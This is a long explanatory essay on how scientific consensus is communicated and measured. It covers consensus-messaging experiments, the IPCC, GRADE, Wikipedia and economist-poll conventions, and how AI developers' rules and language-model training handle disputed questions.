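Researchers can randomly assign people to a message but not to an estimate of how many scientists agree, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the message changes beliefs by changing that estimate. A reader might raise her estimate of agreement and separately conclude that humans are warming the planet because the message treats this as a fact.

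Kahan's broader objection is that people judge who counts as an expert partly by whether the expert's conclusion suits the group they belong to. A conservative whose friends all doubt climate change has little to gain from accepting it and might lose their respect, so she may find reasons to dismiss the 97% figure. Kahan cites a 2016 experiment in which the message backfired among Americans with strong free-market views. John Cook, who had led the count of abstracts, was one of the experiment's two authors.

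Most evidence suggests that telling people experts agree does not generally backfire. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found no sign that the messages backfire, though they may cause some reactance, or irritation at feeling pushed towards a view, among conservatives. In the 2019 experiment, conservatives raised their estimates of agreement more than liberals did, partly because they started lower, at 62% compared with 76%. Their own beliefs about the climate did not shift reliably more than liberals' beliefs did.

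### A test in 27 countries

Almost all of these participants were American. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people on six continents, mostly unpaid volunteers reached through social media and mailing lists. Two-thirds had a university degree. Before seeing any message, the participants thought on average that 85% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The average was 76% in the Chinese sample and almost 90% in the German one.

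The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups. One read the 97% message. Another read the same message plus a sentence saying that 88% of climate scientists agree that climate change is a crisis. The control group read that 97% of dentists recommend brushing one's teeth twice a day, so that merely seeing the number 97 could not explain higher estimates in the other groups. Everyone then read a paragraph about the film *Dune 2*, estimated the agreement again and gave their own views.

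The researchers report the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Men's heights, for example, have a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so a *d* of 0.47 would be a gap of 3.3 cm between the average heights of two groups of men. Most people would notice that gap if the groups stood side by side. A *d* of 0.10 would be a gap of 7 mm, and a *d* of 0.06 would be a gap of 4 mm.

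Another way to read *d* is to convert it into the chance that a random person from the message group gives a higher answer than a random person from the control group. If the message did nothing, that chance would be 50%. The percentages in the table assume that answers follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of the 97% message (*d*) | How often a random reader of the message scores higher |
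|---|---|---|
| Estimated agreement among climate scientists | 0.47 | 63.0% |
| Belief that humans cause climate change | 0.10 | 52.8% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 51.7% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | 51.4% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 50.6% |

The message corrected much of people's mistake about scientists but barely changed their beliefs about the climate. The researchers found no direct effect on support for public action. Their evidence that there was no effect at all is weak, but the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from −0.03 to 0.08, so a large effect is very unlikely.

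Small effects can still matter if a message is cheap to send and reaches many people. If half of a country accepts that humans are the main cause of climate change, moving everyone by a tenth of a standard deviation would raise that share to about 54%. But people who already knew the 97% figure changed their estimates less, so the message would probably have less effect each time it was repeated.

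The message changed the estimates of people on the right, and of people who distrust climate scientists, slightly more than those of others. Their estimates had started further from 97%, so they could change more. When Većkalov and colleagues compared people who had started with the same estimate, those on the left moved more. This fits a weak version of Kahan's objection, in which identity makes people change their estimates less but doesn't push them in the opposite direction.

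The added sentence about a crisis made no difference to belief, worry or support. People had already guessed the level of agreement nearly correctly, so there was little to correct. The sentence was also worded more loosely than the evidence allowed, because the 88% came from a survey of people who had written IPCC reports, not of climate scientists in general. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Communicating Consensus Strengthens Beliefs About Climate Change*, which announces the study, makes a similar slip. It says that between 97% and 99.9% of climate scientists agree, while the study gives that range for the scientific literature, though the two figures may well be close.

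*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues, 2022) pooled 43 experiments on climate change, GM food and vaccination. A single message saying that experts agree raised people's estimates of that agreement by 0.55 standard deviations and their belief in the facts by 0.12. The results for climate change and GM food were very similar, but there were too few experiments on vaccination to draw a conclusion.

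Kerr and Wilson (2018), in *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change*, found that telling people that scientists largely agree GM food is safe made them more likely to think so, apparently by raising their estimates of agreement. An earlier experiment with a message that 90% of scientists think GM food is safe had found no overall effect. Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change* describes researchers explaining what "scientific consensus" means before telling people what most scientists think. This corrected misperceptions about GM food but was less effective on climate change, perhaps because fewer people have a political stake in GM food.

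Results since then have varied by country. *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a large replication in China, reports that the message can increase support for action there, and that it changed perceptions most among people who felt less affected by global warming. In two earlier German experiments, it improved estimates of agreement but barely changed other attitudes. Most Germans already accept human-caused climate change, so there may have been few people left to persuade.

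### Czech doctors and COVID-19 vaccines

Most of these experiments measure opinions a few minutes after the message. In one American experiment, the effect on belief had faded when participants were measured again after six months. *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) found an effect on behaviour that lasted at least nine months.

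In February 2021, shortly before the main vaccine rollout, the researchers surveyed Czech doctors through the Czech Medical Chamber, which every doctor in the country must join. Of the 9,650 who replied, 89% trusted the approved COVID-19 vaccines, 90% had been or planned to be vaccinated, and 95% would recommend vaccination to healthy patients. Only 24% of the doctors contacted replied, so doctors who favored vaccination could have been overrepresented. But 88% of Czech doctors later got vaccinated without being required to.

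The public had a very different impression. In a sample of 2,101 adults, people guessed on average that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the most common guess was 50%. Most people thought doctors were about evenly split, and few thought nearly all were for or against the vaccines. The researchers suspect this impression comes partly from false balance in the media.

On 15 March 2021, a random half of the sample was shown three charts of the doctors' answers, once. Two weeks later, their estimates of doctors' trust were 5 percentage points higher than those of the other half. From July to November, when any adult could get a vaccine, the people who had seen the charts were also more likely to have had one. The difference was 3.5 points with the adjustments for starting differences that the researchers had registered in advance, and 4.4 points with a set chosen by an algorithm. Between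 70% and 75% of the control group had been vaccinated by then, so the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by roughly one in seven.

People who wanted to please the researchers might have falsely said they were vaccinated. To check, the team had a separate polling company ask the same people whether they were vaccinated, and also asked them for details from their official vaccination certificates. Neither check suggested that the charts had made people misreport.

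The lower estimate is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 6.6 percentage points. It is closer to the results of the climate experiments than it looks, because going from 72% to 76% vaccinated is a shift of about 0.1 standard deviations, similar to the shift in beliefs about the climate. Though small, the shift is remarkable because it was in what people did, and because the control group never caught up.

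There are good reasons why it might have. Vaccination is a decision each person makes once or twice, while holding a view on climate policy doesn't commit anyone to act. The vaccine was new, so fewer people had settled opinions. The charts also reported whether doctors were willing to take the vaccine themselves, which is more informative than an opinion. Estimates of doctors' trust rose by only 5 points, while vaccination rose by about 4. Unless nearly everyone who raised their estimate was already close to getting vaccinated, the charts probably also worked in some other way, for example by telling people that their own doctor was likely to recommend the vaccine.

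### Whether to send the message

John Cook, quoted in Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, argues for publicising the 97% consensus because people who think scientists disagree will want to wait until the scientists have finished arguing. Opponents of climate policy have reasoned similarly. In 1991 the Western Fuels Association, an American coal group, spent $510,000 on a campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)", and in 2002 the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised keeping scientific uncertainty at the centre of the debate.

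Warren Pearce and colleagues argued against this approach in *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (2017). They think that repeatedly proving that humans cause global warming distracts from harder questions, such as which policies to adopt, who should pay for them and what people value. They also think agreement on that minimal claim can't force political progress, because most of the political disagreement is about other things. Cook replied that campaigns to make the public doubt the consensus have done damage, and that correcting the public's mistake doesn't stop anyone from discussing policy.

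The experiments show that Cook and van der Linden are right that many people underestimate the agreement and that one sentence corrects much of the error. But that sentence has little or no immediate effect on support for action, as Pearce and colleagues would expect. This doesn't necessarily mean the message failed. Someone can accept that humans are warming the planet and still oppose a carbon tax because of what it would cost her, and telling her again how many scientists agree gives her no new reason to support it.

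In *Who Needs Consensus Anyway?* (2017), the philosopher Kristen Intemann asks whether the public needs a consensus at all. Governments often have to act while experts still disagree, and dissent is a normal part of science. If campaigners rest the case for action on near-unanimity, they imply that a few dissenters would be a good reason to wait. She would rather increase public trust in climate science by addressing people's reasons for distrusting it.

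Some evidence supports her worry. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, cite an experiment in which people supported environmental policies less when they read that about 80% of scientists agreed than when they read that 98% did. Yet 80% is still a large majority, and would be enough agreement for many decisions.

### Working and being a good reason

A consensus message can change people's minds without giving them a good reason. Logemann and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which Americans saw a petition disputing human-caused climate change, with 31,487 signatures supposedly all from American scientists. In the larger experiment, with 755 people, those who saw the petition put agreement among climate scientists at 63%, compared with 72% for those who did not. Those who saw it also supported action slightly less.

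The petition is almost worthless as evidence. People with a degree in almost any science could sign it, and there is no way to tell from it how many declined. Yet it lowered estimates of agreement by more than half as much as the 97% message had raised them in 2019. Van der Linden and colleagues call readers' rule of thumb "consensus implies correctness". A reader who relies on that rule alone will follow the petition as readily as the survey.

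The 97% agreement among climate scientists is a much better reason to believe, because they have examined several independent lines of evidence. But the message leaves out that evidence, so it persuades only readers who already trust climate scientists to have it.

A reader without that trust can reasonably draw a different conclusion. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues argue that a consensus message also shapes what people think of the scientists. Suppose someone believes that climate scientists who dissent lose their jobs. She would expect about 97% of those remaining to agree whether or not humans were warming the planet, so the figure gives her almost no evidence either way. An experiment would record that the consensus did not change her mind, but could not distinguish her from someone who rejects it to keep her friends. She is mistaken about how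 climate science works, but a higher percentage would not correct that mistake. She would need to learn how the scientists reached their conclusion, and what would have happened to one who found good evidence against it.

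## Formats that separate agreement from evidence

The 97% message reports how much climate scientists agree but leaves out their evidence. Climate assessors, medical guideline writers, Wikipedia editors and people who poll economists all follow more detailed rules for reporting on disputed questions, and years of use have shown the flaws in each set.

### Climate findings with two ratings

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates evidence and agreement on separate scales. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the method. Authors call the evidence for a finding limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They call agreement low, medium or high. They can then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. The note has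 different instructions for different parts of the grid:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Give a confidence level or probability if possible, otherwise both ratings | Same as for limited evidence | Give a confidence level or a probability |
| **Medium agreement** | No specific instruction | No specific instruction | Give a confidence level or probability if possible, otherwise both ratings |
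| **Low agreement** | Give both ratings only | No specific instruction | Give a confidence level or probability if possible, otherwise both ratings |

Confidence rises towards the top right, but no cell has a fixed level, so authors must use their judgement and explain it in the chapter. The note also warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. It suggests that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them, which keeps their errors more independent.

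In 2014 the IPCC estimated that about 2°C of additional warming would cost the world between 0.2% and 2% of its income each year. It added that the losses were more likely than not to exceed this range, and rated that finding "limited evidence, high agreement". The combination is reasonable because many of the estimates left out catastrophic changes and other harms. Researchers could agree that the total was probably too low without having measured what was missing.

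Readers sometimes see the agreement rating without the evidence rating. In 2018 the IPCC reported "high agreement" that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could keep warming below 1.5°C, as quoted in Legal Planet's *The IPCC Misses the Mark on Solar Geoengineering* (2020). The Guardian's *Geoengineering may be used to combat global warming, experts say* (2018) put the high agreement under its headline. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* explains that the evidence comes mainly from computer models, which readers would not have learned from that line.

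By 2022 the IPCC reported high agreement that solar radiation modification can't be the main response to climate change. C2G's *Briefing Note on Solar Radiation Modification* (2022) quotes this finding and two others that help readers judge it: limited research has left the risks poorly understood, and a fairly small number of experts, mostly in the Global North, have done most of the work. High agreement within a small group is weaker evidence than high agreement across a large and varied field, but the IPCC's scale can't show the difference.

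The meaning of "agreement" is also unclear. Slides from the IPCC's *Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and on Methods of Assessment* (2026) describe it as agreement "in the literature", which is not the share of experts who hold a view. If it means that studies reach similar results, it overlaps with the evidence scale, which already covers consistency.

A single confidence level combines a rating of the evidence with a rating of agreement, so "medium confidence" can mean that researchers agree on the basis of a few studies, or that they disagree about many. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked IPCC authors to assign confidence levels to several combinations of the two ratings. The IPCC authors gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement. When agreement was high, 12% would not assign any level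 if the evidence was limited, compared with 3% if it was robust. One IPCC author told the researchers that the two ratings can't be "squashed into a single confidence statement".

The IPCC also has a separate probability scale, on which "likely" means 66% to 100%. When Kause and colleagues asked authors what range "likely" with high confidence stood for, only half of the ranges they gave fell within the official one. With medium confidence, 18% did. Many authors seem to have treated lower confidence as a reason to lower the probability, although the guidance note says that confidence is not a probability.

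Members of the public make similar mistakes. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested sentences from IPCC reports on people in 24 countries, who took the probabilities to be closer to 50% than the IPCC meant. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. These readers were interpreting words such as "likely", so the study doesn't show whether they would understand "limited evidence, high agreement". The confidence levels may be even less informative, because, as Future Earth's *Medium confusion* points out, "high confidence" at the end of a general statement can seem to mean only "we think that".

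### Certainty and recommendations in medicine

More than 100 medical organisations, including the World Health Organization, use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). It rates the certainty of the evidence about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Assessors rate each outcome separately, because the evidence can be good for a drug's effect on pain but poor for its effect on survival.

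1. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low.
2. Assessors lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem they find. The problems are a risk of bias in how researchers ran the studies, unexplained differences between results, patients or treatments unlike those in question, too little data for a precise estimate, and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished.
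3. They can raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have made the effect look smaller than it is.

Barry Marshall's 1988 ulcer trial predates GRADE but shows how the steps work. The trial was randomised, but its best-known result compares patients who got rid of the infection with patients who didn't. Those groups weren't randomly assigned, so the evidence for that comparison would start at low. Ulcers came back four times as often in patients who were still infected, and a difference that large usually justifies raising the rating to moderate. A stricter assessor might lower it back to low because the trial had only 100 patients. The fact that most specialists still blamed acid would not lower the rating, because expert agreement is not one of the criteria.

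The panel that writes a guideline then decides separately whether to recommend the treatment, and whether the recommendation is strong or weak. It considers the certainty of the evidence, but also harms, costs and what patients value. In 2007 the WHO published a strong recommendation to give the antiviral drug oseltamivir to people with H5N1 bird flu, although it rated the evidence as very low quality. There were no trials in such patients, but more than half of those with confirmed infections had died, the drug was fairly safe and there was no better option.

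Conversely, a panel can be sure that a course of chemotherapy adds a few months to life and still recommend it only weakly, because many patients would rather avoid the side effects.

Keeping the two ratings apart is useful only if readers notice both. A patient who hears that the WHO "strongly recommends" a drug will probably assume the evidence for it is strong, and will often be wrong. Paul Alexander and colleagues (2014) found that more than half of the strong recommendations in WHO guidelines using GRADE rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. GRADE advises making such recommendations only in special circumstances, such as a life-threatening illness.

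Assessors using GRADE can also disagree, as with the ulcer trial, but they have to say which step they disagree about. GRADE is harder to use outside medicine. No one can run a randomised trial to find out whether a virus escaped from a laboratory in 2019, and few historical or economic questions have many comparable studies.

### Space in proportion to sources

Wikipedia's neutrality policy covers how much space to give each view, which neither the IPCC nor GRADE addresses. Under its rule of due weight, an article should include the significant views published in reliable sources, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. The policy expressly rules out using a view's "prevalence among Wikipedia editors or the general public" to decide its weight.

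The policy's example is the article on the Earth, which doesn't mention the people who now believe the Earth is flat. Their belief has a separate article. David Jordan thought a large rise in the number of flat-earthers would earn them more attention from the BBC. Such a rise might lengthen the article about their belief, but it wouldn't change the article about the planet unless the view of the planet in reliable sources also changed.

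Critics object that this only moves the argument to the choice of sources, because whoever decides which sources are reliable decides which views are prominent. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, wants it to abolish its lists of disfavoured sources and allow competing articles on the same subject. The choice of sources mattered in 2021, when editors argued over whether the origin of COVID-19 was a medical question, for which Wikipedia prefers reviews in medical journals, or one for which newspapers were acceptable sources. At the time, the medical literature mostly favoured an animal source, while newspapers covered the laboratory theory heavily.

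Arguing about sources instead of individual claims still has some value. Wikipedia editors can examine how often a newspaper gets its facts wrong without first settling where a virus came from, and they then have to apply the answer to every subject. In 2017, for example, they decided that the *Daily Mail* was generally unreliable. The discussions are public, so outsiders can check the reasons. This is less reassuring if the editors who take part share the same politics, since they may be stricter with newspapers they dislike.

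By design, the rule also makes Wikipedia slow to reflect new findings. If Wikipedia had existed in 1988, its article on ulcers would have focused mostly on stress and acid, with only a sentence or two on Marshall's trial until its findings reached textbooks and reviews. Due weight therefore follows something close to expert agreement, and reflects the evidence only after experts have accepted it.

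Readers also never see the proportions, only a long passage and a short one, and have to guess what the difference means. They may guess wrong, since the five-to-one panel in Schmid and colleagues' vaccine experiments did not seem to help viewers.

### Economists and the minimum wage

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly asks panels of prominent economists whether they agree with a statement about policy. Each economist also rates their confidence in the answer from 1 to 10, and the centre publishes the results both raw and weighted by confidence. Koehler used the panels' results in his experiment on economists' comments.

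In 2013 the Clark Center asked whether raising the US federal minimum wage to $9 an hour "would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment". At the time it was $7.25. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of economists:

| Answer | Economists | Share of all 38 | Share of the 34 left after removing the bottom row | Share weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
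| Agree | 13 | 34% | 38% | 40% |
| Uncertain | 9 | 24% | 26% | 22% |
| Disagree | 12 | 32% | 35% | 38% |
| No opinion or no answer | 4 | 11% | | |

Agreement rises from 34% in the raw results to 40% in the confidence-weighted results. The Clark Center's *Methodology* explains that the raw figures include panel members who didn't answer, while the weighted figures leave them out. That difference accounts for about four of the six points. Weighting by confidence accounts for the other two, and it raised the share who disagreed by slightly more, so the rise doesn't show that the economists who agreed were more confident.

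Weighting mainly shrinks the uncertain group, from 26% to 22%. Its members must have rated their confidence about a fifth lower than the others. But a low rating from someone who answered "uncertain" is ambiguous. An economist who has read every study and found them inconclusive could reasonably put 10, while one who has read none could put 1. If well-informed doubters give themselves low ratings, the weighted figures make the profession look more decided than it is. In an analysis of 7,024 of the panel's votes, pstblog (2016) found that confidence tends to be higher when economists agree or disagree strongly, so weighting also favours emphatic answers.

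Nobody tests whether economists who report more confidence are right more often. Grofman and colleagues' rule weights each vote by how likely the voter is to be right, and self-rated confidence is a poor substitute for that likelihood.

The near tie in 2013 also exaggerates how much the economists disagreed. Joseph Altonji wrote that a modest increase would have a small negative effect on employment. Richard Schmalensee wrote that there would surely be some effect but that "noticeably" seemed a reach. These opinions are almost the same, and whether they count as agreeing depends on how one interprets "noticeably".

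The results changed when later polls used a different adverb or none. In 2015, 26% agreed that a minimum wage of $15 by 2020 would make employment among low-wage workers "substantially lower". In 2021, 45% agreed that $15 "would lower employment for low-wage workers in many states". Much of the difference could come from dropping "substantially". In 2021 Abhijit Banerjee asked the Clark Center's pollsters whether he should answer yes or no if wages doubled and employment fell by 1%. Since September 2022 the centre has described the size of effects only as "substantial" or "measurable", and it has published a definition of each.

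The same poll can produce very different headlines. Bloomberg reported the 45% from 2021. FEE's *Bloomberg Article Misleads by Omitting Key Detail about Economists Surveyed* (2021) criticizes Bloomberg for omitting that only 14% disagreed, and calculates that 76% of those with a definite view expected job losses. Both numbers are correct. FEE, which campaigns for free markets, reached the higher one by excluding the 33% who were uncertain. Their doubt was probably the most informative result on this question, since several of them had little evidence to draw on because earlier increases were much smaller.

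The 2013 poll had a second statement, which separated the policy from its effects much as GRADE does. On the panel, 47% agreed and 11% disagreed that the harm from a $9 minimum wage would be small enough, compared with the benefits to low-skilled workers, to make the increase desirable. A writer who reported only the first statement would leave readers thinking the panel was evenly split on whether to raise the minimum wage.

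None of these percentages shows what evidence the economists had, or whether it has changed since. In 2024 California raised the minimum wage at large fast-food chains to $20. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (2025) estimates that such restaurants had lost about 3.5% of their jobs after two years. Dube (2026), in *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, analysed the same two sets of government figures in 32 ways. For every 10% rise in pay, his results range from a 2.9% loss of jobs to a 2.6% gain. Readers can learn from these studies, but not from the 2013 vote, that the likely effect is modest and that its direction depends on the method.

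### What fits in a short answer

An AI assistant often has only a few sentences to answer a disputed question, and some of the four conventions work better than others when shortened.

| Convention | What it counts | What it leaves out | What fits in a sentence or two |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC ratings | The quality of the evidence, and agreement in the research literature | How many experts agree, how independent they are, and what the public thinks | Both ratings, if the answer explains them in ordinary words |
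| GRADE | The certainty of evidence about an effect, and separately the case for acting on it | How many experts or members of the public agree | The certainty, the recommendation and the main reason for each |
| Wikipedia's due weight | How prominent a view is in reliable sources | Public opinion, and evidence those sources haven't yet taken up | Very little, because a view that deserves 5% of the space gets five words in a hundred |
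| Clark Center polls | The opinions of a chosen panel and how sure its members say they are | The evidence, and whether confident members are right more often | The raw numbers, if the exact statement and the share who are uncertain go with them |

Only the IPCC rates both agreement and evidence, and it does so in just four words. But those words are technical terms, and most users won't have read the guidance note. For the 2014 finding on economic losses, an assistant could instead say that researchers largely agreed the true cost was higher than the published estimates, but few studies had measured the part those estimates left out.

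## What developers ask of assistants, and what assistants do

The companies that build AI assistants have written rules for answering disputed questions. OpenAI publishes its rules for ChatGPT in the Model Spec, and Anthropic sets out its rules for Claude in a constitution. Each company trains its models to follow its document, though OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target and doesn't claim that its models already follow it perfectly.

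### Acceptance and evidential support

In the Spec of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to describe the significant views fairly when a topic has several perspectives, particularly views supported by reliable sources, and to give the strongest arguments for each. The assistant should also allocate attention to these views "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

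That phrase names two quantities, and OpenAI doesn't explain which should win when they conflict. It also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Suppose someone asks whether GM food is safe and the assistant has 300 words:

- Among US adults who gave an answer in 2014, about 61% called GM food unsafe. If their acceptance decides, the case that it is unsafe gets about 180 words.
- Among AAAS scientists, 88% called it safe, so the case against gets at most 36 words.
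- A writer who went by evidential support, and thought the case against deserved 5% of the space, would give it 15 words.
- A writer who averaged public acceptance and evidential support would give it about 100 words.

An assistant could defend any of these answers by citing the same phrase.

Elsewhere in the same section, OpenAI says that on factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Evidence therefore seems to take priority over popularity on purely factual questions, and the 180-word case against GM food would break the rules.

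OpenAI says that on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally present relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. A social norm is largely a fact about what people in a society accept, so OpenAI is asking for something close to how common a view is. Reporting this is easier to defend on moral questions than on factual ones, because there is no agreed way to measure the evidence for a moral view. But norms differ between countries, and a user who learns what is normal in one hasn't learned whether it is right. OpenAI makes an exception for grave human rights violations such as slavery and genocide, which the assistant should clearly call wrong even if a society has accepted them.

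Many disputed questions, such as whether shops should have to label GM food, are partly factual and partly moral. An assistant can separate the two parts and apply a different rule to each, but OpenAI doesn't tell it to.

OpenAI also rejects "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. In its example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, and the assistant should say yes rather than call it a complex question with many perspectives. Like the rule against false balance in news, this leaves whoever applies it to judge which opposing views are valid. A view could count as valid because it has good evidence or because many people hold it.

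The sample answers in the Spec don't resolve this. The approved answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy has 54 words in favor and 64 against. In a Pew Research Center survey in early 2025, 58% of US adults wanted higher tax rates on household incomes above $400,000, so an answer in proportion to public acceptance would have given more space to the case in favor. The sample doesn't mention public opinion or how much economists agree.

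Another example is about whether to adopt a dog from a shelter or buy one from a breeder. The answer that OpenAI marks as a violation begins by calling adoption "often considered the better choice", then lists reasons for adopting. That opening appeals to popularity, but OpenAI objects only to the answer's moralising tone.

Two other rules limit what an assistant may leave out. It should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. An assistant would probably break this rule if it replied only that most Americans think GM food is unsafe and left out the National Academies' review. It also should not steer users by selectively omitting viewpoints. Someone could call it selective omission to give only the evidence, because that leaves out the view of more than half the public.

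Users can also override the default of objectivity, as can developers who build products on OpenAI's models. In one of the Spec's examples, a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it does so. OpenAI notes that the person asking may not know about the instruction. That person gets an answer whose balance reflects neither how common each view is nor how well supported it is.

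OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later update to the Spec, on 18 August 2026, that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters because questions often assume a common view, as in "Why is GM food bad for you?", and an assistant that simply answers the question accepts that view.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including honesty and human agency. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can now take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. It should also avoid telling people what they seem to want to hear.

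Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The examples of objectivity in the 2025 version had a similar weakness, since none of them was a factual question on which the popular answer conflicts with the evidence.

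### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic released its constitution on 21 January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses it directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank possible responses.

In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when that means disagreeing with official scientific or government bodies. This is a clearer commitment to evidential support than OpenAI's phrase about attention. On political topics, Anthropic also asks Claude to represent multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking.

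Under the second instruction, whether a model includes other views depends on whether experts agree. This will usually lead to the same answer as the first instruction, because experts tend to agree where the evidence is good. But the two would have led to different answers if someone had asked about the cause of ulcers in 1988. A model that looked for an empirical consensus would have found one for stress and acid and might have left out infection, while a model that matched its confidence to the evidence would have told the user about Marshall's trial.

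"Consensus" also needs a reference group. Scientists largely agree that GM food is safe, but the public doesn't. Choosing the group is even harder for moral questions, since there is no obvious set of experts whose agreement would settle whether euthanasia should be legal.

The instruction about official bodies has a drawback too. It would have helped with ulcers in 1988, but it also allows Claude to contradict a health agency based on its own reading of the evidence, and a lone reader who disagrees with an agency is often wrong. Whether users benefit depends on how reliable Claude's reading is compared with the agency's, which will vary by subject.

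More specific instructions may help. Anthropic says it can give Claude supplementary guidelines on matters such as medical advice, often because the company has knowledge or context that Claude lacks. It wants Claude to prioritize these guidelines over more general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution.

More broadly, Mowshowitz says that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Outsiders can check more easily whether a model has followed a rule than whether it has shown good judgement. That advantage is smaller when the rule can be read in several ways, as rules about a view's acceptance and evidential support can.

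### Neutrality by order and by approval

In July 2025 the US president signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles in their contracts.

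Neither principle requires a model to follow public opinion. The first is close to a demand for evidential support, and it is sensible to keep it separate from the second. But when one party's voters mostly accept a fact and the other's mostly don't, a model that states the fact satisfies the first principle and may seem to half the country to violate the second. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma, so the government demands neutrality but has already taken a side on a question where people want a neutral answer. The order applies only to models that the government buys, though a company may find it easier to train one model for everyone.

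Jonathan Stray, who studies AI and political conflict at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed measuring neutrality by asking people whether they approve of an answer. He considers an answer to a controversial question neutral if people on each side approve of it equally, and as much as possible. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with everything in it. For example, an opponent of hunting can think an answer describes the dispute fairly even though it includes the hunters' case.

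Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of people support a ban on hunting and 20% oppose it. One draft answer wins approval from 90% of supporters and 30% of opponents, and another wins 65% from each. The first would win a simple vote, with 78% approval overall against 65%. Under equal approval, the second wins because each side counts the same, whatever its size. The second also beats a bland answer that wins 40% from each side.

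Popularity can still affect the choice of sides, because someone has to decide which groups are large or serious enough to have their approval counted, and people who believe the Earth is flat presumably wouldn't be included. Equal approval is also a poor test of a factual answer. Parents who believe that vaccines cause autism may disapprove of any answer that plainly says vaccines don't, and an assistant could raise their approval by being vague. An approval score is useful for judging whether an answer on hunting or taxes treats people fairly, but factual accuracy needs a separate standard.

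In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats saw most models as leaning left. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people saw less slant. These results are good evidence of how the answers came across, but they don't show whether the answers were accurate, because a correct answer can seem slanted to someone who has the facts wrong.

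### How popularity gets in unannounced

An assistant can favour a common view without ever mentioning a poll. One reason is the way models learn from text. In its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. Suppose that 70% of the passages that begin "GM food is" continue with "unsafe" and 30% with "safe". If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of q, its average penalty for bad predictions is:

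−(0.7 × log q + 0.3 × log(1 − q))

This is lowest when q is 0.7, so the best prediction is the share of passages that make the claim. The evidence affects the prediction only through what people write. The share of passages also doesn't measure how common a view is, because it counts a campaigner who writes a thousand posts a thousand times and leaves out anyone who writes nothing.

Models also learn context, so a good one predicts "safe" in a scientific review and "unsafe" on a campaign website. Later training has to teach it which kind of document to imitate when somebody asks a question. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and tested models on them. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, apparently because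 they were better at imitating what people write. Those models are long out of date, and developers have since trained their successors to avoid many of the same mistakes.

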